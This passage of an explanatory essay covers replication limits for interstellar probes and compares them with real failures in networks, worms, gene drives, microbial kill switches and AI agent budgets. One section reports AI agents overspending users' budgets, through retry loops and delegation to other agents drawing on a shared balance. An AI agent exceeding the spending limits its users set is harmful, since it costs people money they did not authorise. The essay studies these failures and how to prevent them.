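Some inherited faults would stop replication instead of freeing it from the limit. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Axel Kowald compares a probe's factory to a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so an inaccurate ribosome helps make other inaccurate ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, the errors grow until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above it, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

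A factory that cuts and welds slightly inaccurately could likewise build a less accurate factory, even if every bit of the blueprint stayed correct. Kowald illustrates this with a simple model, in which a probe's level of function after n generations is

S(n) = q^n.

The time needed to build the next probe is k/(S − S_d), where S is the fraction of function a probe retains and S_d is the level at which building stops. In the example, each generation has 95 per cent of the function of the one before (q = 0.95), building stops at 10 per cent, and k is 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. With stars 5 light-years apart and a flight time of 500 years between them, probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They fail after about 45 generations and so never get beyond 225 light-years.

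Error-correcting codes address the error threshold described by the chemist Manfred Eigen, but not Kowald's problem. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) defines that threshold as the greatest length of information that a replicator can maintain at a given error rate. For example, if each of a billion bits has a one-in-a-billion chance of an error, only 37 per cent of blueprints will be perfect copies.

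Kowald accepts that builders could make probes accurate enough to avoid collapse but thinks they would have no reason to. Extra accuracy takes time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This argument is weaker for builders planning a galaxy-wide mission who care about its final size. Ellery replied in 2025 that error-correcting codes and generation limits prevent the catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration can maintain manufacturing quality. Only measurement and calibration address Kowald's point about hardware. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, also disputes that probes must fail after some number of generations and concludes that they could spread across the Galaxy under favourable starting conditions.

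Wear would be a poor substitute for a cap. At the density of stars near the Sun, Kowald's sphere would contain about 190,000 stars. If each generation lost 1 per cent of its function instead of 5, probes would last for 229 generations and spread about 1,145 light-years, through a sphere containing over 130 times as many stars. Wear also might not stop a family that had lost its limit. In the original example, probes would still have about half their function after 14 generations, and the budget counter might fail long before the factory did.

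### Mutants that replace the originals

A mutant that ignored the limit might also consume other probes for their materials. Forgan had modelled this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, in which the two populations typically rise and fall in cycles. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argued that a mutant would still be able to mine asteroids and so would not depend on its prey. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, their model is

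dx/dt = αx − βxy − mx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + mx.

The originals replicate at rate α, lose probes to predators at a rate set by β, and turn into mutants at rate m. The mutants gain from predation (δ), die at rate γ and replicate from other material at rate A. Because of this last term, Ay, the mutant population grows even without prey as long as A is greater than γ. In one example that starts with 300 of each, the originals soon die out and the mutants then multiply about as fast as the originals would have without mutation. The same happens if mutation occurs only once.

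The original probes in this model have no cap. Under a replication budget, they would stop building copies when their units ran out, while mutants without a limit would continue. Probes that obey the cap therefore can't contain a runaway family by outbreeding it.

The model also leaves out distance, treating all probes as if they could meet. Wiley had argued that predators would struggle to catch probes that keep moving outward, since both have to stop and build at each star. Mutants might then replace the originals in settled regions without overtaking those at the frontier. This would slow the destruction of the original probes but would not limit the number of mutants.

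Chen and colleagues advise against a kill code that stops a probe from gathering material when it no longer recognizes the original design as its own kind. Linking the two functions might let one mutation damage both and create predators that feed only on the original probes. They want the total population to keep growing, so they prefer mutants that can also mine. Makers who want a cap prefer mutants that cannot, so linking functions is useful to them if damage to the budget check also stops the factory. The encrypted blueprint works this way, while a separate kill code can fail and leave the factory running.

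## Copy limits that failed in networks, engineered genes and software agents

Nobody has operated a self-replicating probe, but engineers have worked with messages, programs and genes that copy themselves, and with software agents that divide a budget. In several cases, the copying or spending exceeded the limit the designers had set.

### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, was unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the outage to one status message that had turned into three.

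Small computers called IMPs passed data around the network, much as routers do now. Each IMP regularly issued an update about its working lines, and every IMP that received it copied it to all its neighbours, so the update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Two rules limited this copying. No IMP could issue more than a dozen updates a minute, and an IMP forwarded an update only if it was newer than the last one it had accepted from the same source.

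The IMPs numbered updates from 0 to 63, then started again at 0, so that they could tell which of two updates was newer. An update counted as newer if its number was ahead of the other's by at most about half the cycle. A faulty IMp apparently dropped bits while resending update 44. In binary, 44 is 101100. Changing one 1 to a 0 gives 101000, or 40, and changing another gives 001000, or 8. Under the rule, 40 was newer than 8, 44 was newer than 40, and 8 was newer than 44. Every IMP therefore kept accepting and forwarding the three updates in turn, which left little time or memory for anything else. The IMP that had issued the original update was off the network throughout.

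The limit of a dozen a minute did not help, because it applied only to new updates. A checksum protected each update in transit, but an IMP resending an update rebuilt it from stored tables. The designers had chosen not to check those tables at every use because they thought it would take too much processing. The hardware could also detect dropped bits, but staff had switched that feature off because it raised too many false alarms, and each one halted a machine until somebody visited it.

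Restarting one IMP at a time didn't help, because its neighbours sent it the same updates again. Restarting all of them at once would have ended the problem immediately. Within an hour, the staff had worked out how to make every IMP ignore updates from the original source. Delivering this fix took several more hours because they could reach most of the machines only through the crippled network. They later changed the rule so that an update numbered exactly 32 ahead no longer counted as newer. This breaks the cycle, but Rosen could not rule out related faults.

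A similar collapse is mainly a risk for probes that rely on shared counts. If probes relayed one another's announcements, false ones could circulate in the same way, and a repaired probe would pick them up again from its neighbours. Sequence numbers long enough never to repeat would remove this cause. A split budget is less exposed because a probe's share does not depend on messages it relays. The share does depend on stored records, so a parent that rebuilds a certificate from memory before resending it needs a checksum on the memory as well as on the message.

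### The worm programs at Xerox PARC

Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe harmless programs that spread across idle computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 machines on one network. Each part of a worm, called a segment, ran on its own machine and stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. To add a segment, an existing one checked that a machine was idle, restarted it over the network and sent it a copy of the program. The segments regularly exchanged status messages. If one stopped sending them, the others treated it as failed and selected one of the remaining segments to find a replacement.

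One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning it had crashed dozens of machines. When they restarted one, the worm loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that new segments could no longer start properly. The worm therefore stayed below its target size and kept spreading to more machines.

The limit failed because it applied only to segments running at the same time, so a segment that crashed on arrival did not count toward it. If the worm had instead carried a limit of ten copies in total, it could have crashed at most ten machines, provided the corruption had not changed that limit.

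Some of the machines were behind locked doors that morning. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that would stop every worm. It worked, but it left 100 dead machines around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so someone had to go to each one.

The worms could also outgrow their limit without any corruption. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnected the middle, each segment would presume the other dead and recruit a new partner, making two worms of two segments each. This repeats the refund error described earlier of treating silence as proof of death. The error would be worse in a large population of probes. If a mission had to keep 1,000 probes alive and ten groups of them lost contact with each other, each group might rebuild to 1,000, for a total of 10,000.

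Shoch and Hupp had the segments exchange more information. A segment that kept having trouble receiving messages from the others was programmed to treat the fault as its own and shut down. A separate program watched the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After these changes the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. Probes could use the self-shutdown rule more easily than the watcher, which needed prompt reports from every segment. But a probe at the frontier may hear nothing for years even when it is working properly.

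### The Morris worm's one exception in seven

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on 2 November 1988 with a simpler limit of one copy per computer. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy before settling there. Morris feared that administrators would defeat it by making their machines always report a copy, so the program ignored such reports about one time in seven.

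The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often the worm would query the same computer. Copies piled up until machines slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Shutting down a machine removed the copies running on it, and Morris had expected routine shutdowns to keep the numbers low, but the worm reinfected machines faster than they were shut down. Ending the outbreak required administrators to disconnect their computers and programmers at several universities to analyze the worm and circulate fixes. Morris and a friend had sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the congested network delayed it until it was too late to help.

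An exception of this kind lets copies keep multiplying instead of stopping at a higher fixed limit. If every copy tries an occupied machine once an hour and one attempt in seven succeeds, their number grows by 14 per cent an hour and doubles about every five hours. At Freitas's rate of one ship every 500 years, probes that ignored a used-up copy budget one time in seven would double roughly every 2,600 years until they ran out of material.

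Probe builders who relied on a shared count would be tempted to add an override for the same reason Morris added his exception, because a false report that the cap had been reached could halt their whole mission. With a split budget, no message from another probe can use up a probe's units, so the builders have less to guard against.

### Gene drives that run down

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Recent versions use CRISPR, in which a short guide RNA directs an enzyme to cut DNA at a matching sequence. The enzyme cuts the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome. A drive that carries all the parts needed for this copying can spread through a whole species from a small release.

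*Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a gene drive whose parts run out. Element C helps copy element B, and B helps copy A, which carries the trait the designers want to spread. No element helps copy itself. *Daisy-chain gene drives* (Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) explains that under ideal conditions, carriers make extra copies of every element except the last remaining link in the chain. Natural selection gradually removes C. B then stops spreading and disappears, followed by A.

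Noble and colleagues simulated a chain of five populations in which neighbours exchanged 1 per cent of their members each generation. They released carriers of a daisy-chain drive into the first population, enough to make up 15 per cent of it. The trait reached nearly every animal there, about 80 per cent of the second population and 20 per cent of the third, and it hardly appeared in the last two. An ordinary self-copying drive took over all five. The daisy chain limits the spread, but not to a preset number. Its reach depends on the size of the release, how reliably the copying works and how much the animals migrate. Noble and colleagues acknowledge that the chain alone can't keep engineered genes out of neighbouring populations.

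It could also fail completely. If the chromosomes exchange DNA so that the guide RNA for copying B moves from C into A, then A and B would help copy each other without C. Noble and colleagues call this loop a necklace and expect that it could spread worldwide. This is only a prediction so far. A review of European safety guidelines, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020), still describes daisy-chain drives as theoretical.

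Such exchanges are most likely between similar stretches of DNA, and guide RNAs normally share most of their sequence. Noble and colleagues therefore designed dozens of variants that differed as much as possible. In human cells, 15 of these worked about as well as the original, enough for a chain of five elements. Nobody had yet tested whether such a chain stays intact in a large animal population.

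The daisy chain resembles Ellery's tail of memory cells because both limit copying with a part that runs out. The necklace shows that either limit could fail if another part took over that part's job, as telomerase does in tumours, even if the original part was undamaged.

### How often kill switches fail

Biologists have measured how often engineered limits fail in microbes. A kill switch is a set of genes that kills the cell under chosen conditions, for example when it leaves the factory and no longer receives some chemical. A related method, synthetic auxotrophy, makes the cell dependent on a substance it won't find outside. Researchers measure the escape frequency by putting a known number of living cells into conditions that should stop them growing and counting the colonies that grow anyway.

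The table compares some results with the one-in-10-trillion chance of escape that a mission of 100 billion probes would need. The last column shows each frequency multiplied by 100 billion.

| System or standard | Escape frequency | Escapes in 100 billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| 18 strains dependent on the drug theophylline | 1.8 to 29 per million, most at the limit of detection | Up to 180,000 to 2.9 million |
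| Guideline of the US National Institutes of Health | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 |
| Yeast switch with two triggers | Below 1 in a billion for over six days | Fewer than 100 |
| Several growth limits combined | 1 in 10 billion | 10 |
| Needed for a 1 per cent risk to the mission | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01 |

The theophylline results come from *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* (2026). *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* (2026) reports the two-trigger switch built by Maneira and colleagues. The guideline and the combined figure come from Bisson's *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (2025).

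Even the lowest of these escape frequencies is 1,000 times too high to keep the risk to 1 per cent for 100 billion probes, although it would do so for 100 million. The comparison is rough, because an escape frequency is the share of cells that survive a test, including descendants of mutants that arose before the test began, and not the chance of failure in a single division. The cells also lacked the digital error correction that a probe could carry. Still, these limits operated inside real replicators. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* concludes that a lethal circuit controlled by one gene will almost certainly fail somewhere in a population large enough to treat a field.

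Adding copies of the switch reduces escapes less than one might expect. *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies* (Lamb and colleagues, 2025) describes yeast that makes a poison unless it receives camphor. Bisson notes in a commentary on the work that strains with several copies of the switch escaped less often than strains with one, but still escaped. In several of them, one copy had apparently mutated and the cell had then used it as a template to overwrite a working copy. Probes that keep spare copies of a budget program could fail the same way if they repaired one copy from another without first checking which was right.

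*Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Umashankar, Choi and Nygård, 2026) describes another yeast switch, which cuts genes the cell can't live without. Some cells escaped through mutations in the guide RNA and others through mutations in the target gene. Using two guides at once lowered the escape frequency, but the cultures still resumed growing. According to the *Klebsiella* review, multiplying published escape frequencies is not a valid way to estimate the strength of a combined system, because researchers measured them in different species and by different methods.

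Kill switches also become less reliable over time. Most leak a little poison even when they are off, so a cell that loses the switch grows faster than its neighbours. According to *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes* (2024), these mutants come to dominate a culture as researchers repeatedly transfer it to fresh medium. Lamb and colleagues question the one-in-100-million guideline partly because the result depends on how long the experimenter waits. The two-trigger switch held for six days, whereas a galaxy-wide mission would take at least tens of thousands of years. A budget check need not slow a probe while units remain, so mutants without it would gain nothing at first, but they would be the only probes still building once the units ran out.

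The measured escape rate also depends on what is counted. *Microbiome-guided rhizosphere engineering for sustainable remediation of agricultural soil contaminants* describes a CRISPR switch that stopped most cells from forming colonies but left many of its target genes intact. The escape rate was several orders of magnitude higher when measured by surviving genes than by colonies. Similarly, a disabled probe could still hold a complete blueprint and unspent units, which another probe might recover.

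### Software agents that overspent

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and each call to the model is usually billed by the amount of text. An agent can also hand part of a task to other agents, along with the right to spend. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) uses public bug reports on 21 software projects to document 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which such systems spent more than their users intended. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported budget problems, so the cases show that overruns recur but not how common they are.

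The largest loss was about $2,150. In another case, a fault in a coding agent cost one user $235 in four days. Khan also gathered 47 related reports, mostly of tools that had no spending limit. Of all 110 entries, 27 involved agents that kept retrying a failed step, and 11 involved agents that delegated work to several others. Developers often fixed a fault within days of hearing about it, but Khan found no case in which anyone had caught the fault before it cost a user money.

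Khan recreated the delegation fault by letting several agents draw on one shared balance without proper coordination, and they overspent in all 30 trials. Two other versions never overspent. One locked the balance while an agent was using it. The other was written in the programming language Rust so that splitting a budget into two shares uses up the original. If a programmer tries to spend the original after the split, the program won't compile. This is the same rule as a probe's handoff, enforced before the program runs. However, the compiler checks only the written program. Khan leaves open whether the guarantee holds in the running machine code, and the check would not stop a probe from restoring an old backup.

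Other tests compared the kinds of limit that developers already use. Tools that limit the number of steps an agent may take exceeded a spending cap by as much as 1,395 per cent, because the cost of a step varies widely. A generation counter has the same weakness when the number of offspring varies. Tools that added up the cost after each call did better but always allowed one call too many. Khan's Rust version set aside enough money before each call and never exceeded the cap, but it reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost. Probes would not need to reserve extra as long as each build used exactly one unit.

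Zhu and Wang, whose nine forced crashes caused no overspending, tested more kinds of failure. One program kept the ledger and another carried out the paid actions, each with its own database. Zhu and Wang killed each program just before and just after it saved each important step, such as reserving a unit or accepting a request. They also had a replaced worker send an outdated request, and let an action finish after its worker had lost its authority. These runs also stayed within budget. When Zhu and Wang deliberately allowed refunds after a timeout, the system overspent and the checking program detected it.

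A separate model used a weaker rule for combining two shares, which accepted old certificates as current. A search soon found a sequence of steps that left eight live claims on four units. For probes, the equivalent would be accepting a share from a restored backup.

These tests leave out two things that are important for probes. The working programs never transferred units between ledgers, which is what a parent does when it gives its child a share. Zhu and Wang examined transfers only in their models. They also assumed that nothing corrupts the stored ledger, but corrupted storage brought down the ARPANET.

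### Which failures would have ended unaided

Runaway copying stops without help only when it uses up something it can't replace. The table applies this test to each case.

| Case | What could have ended it unaided | What did end it |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET updates | Nothing, since old updates kept returning | Staff told the IMPs to ignore one source |
| PARC worm | A shortage of idle machines | A stop packet, then people restarting machines |
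| Morris worm | Nothing, since restarted machines caught it again | Administrators disconnecting and repairing computers |
| Daisy-chain necklace (predicted) | A shortage of animals without the drive | It has not happened |
| Escaped microbes | A shortage of food | The end of the experiment |
| Agent overruns | An empty prepaid account | Users noticing, then developers fixing the fault |

A probe that copied its share once would be like an agent with a prepaid account, because the extra units would eventually run out. A probe that lost its limit altogether would be more like the PARC worm, but with far more to consume. The worm ran short of machines at about 100, whereas a single small moon could supply 40,000 ships.

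People ended all three network failures, and they had to reach the machines to do it. At PARC the stop packet worked because even the runaway segments could still receive it and the whole network was in one building. The ARPANET staff and Morris had to send their remedies through networks that the faults had clogged. Runaway probes would not block signals between stars, but a remedy could take thousands of years to arrive, and a probe with a damaged receiver or stop routine would not act on it.

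Rosen proposed that each IMP watch its own processes and, if one took too much time, go into standby until the operators restarted it. A probe could likewise shut down its factory if the factory built too fast or tried to build with no units left. With no operators nearby, a false alarm might shut the factory down for good. That would leave the mission with fewer probes but would not break the cap, so makers who put the cap first should accept it. They might still be tempted to disable the safeguard if it triggered too often, as the ARPANET staff did with their error detector.
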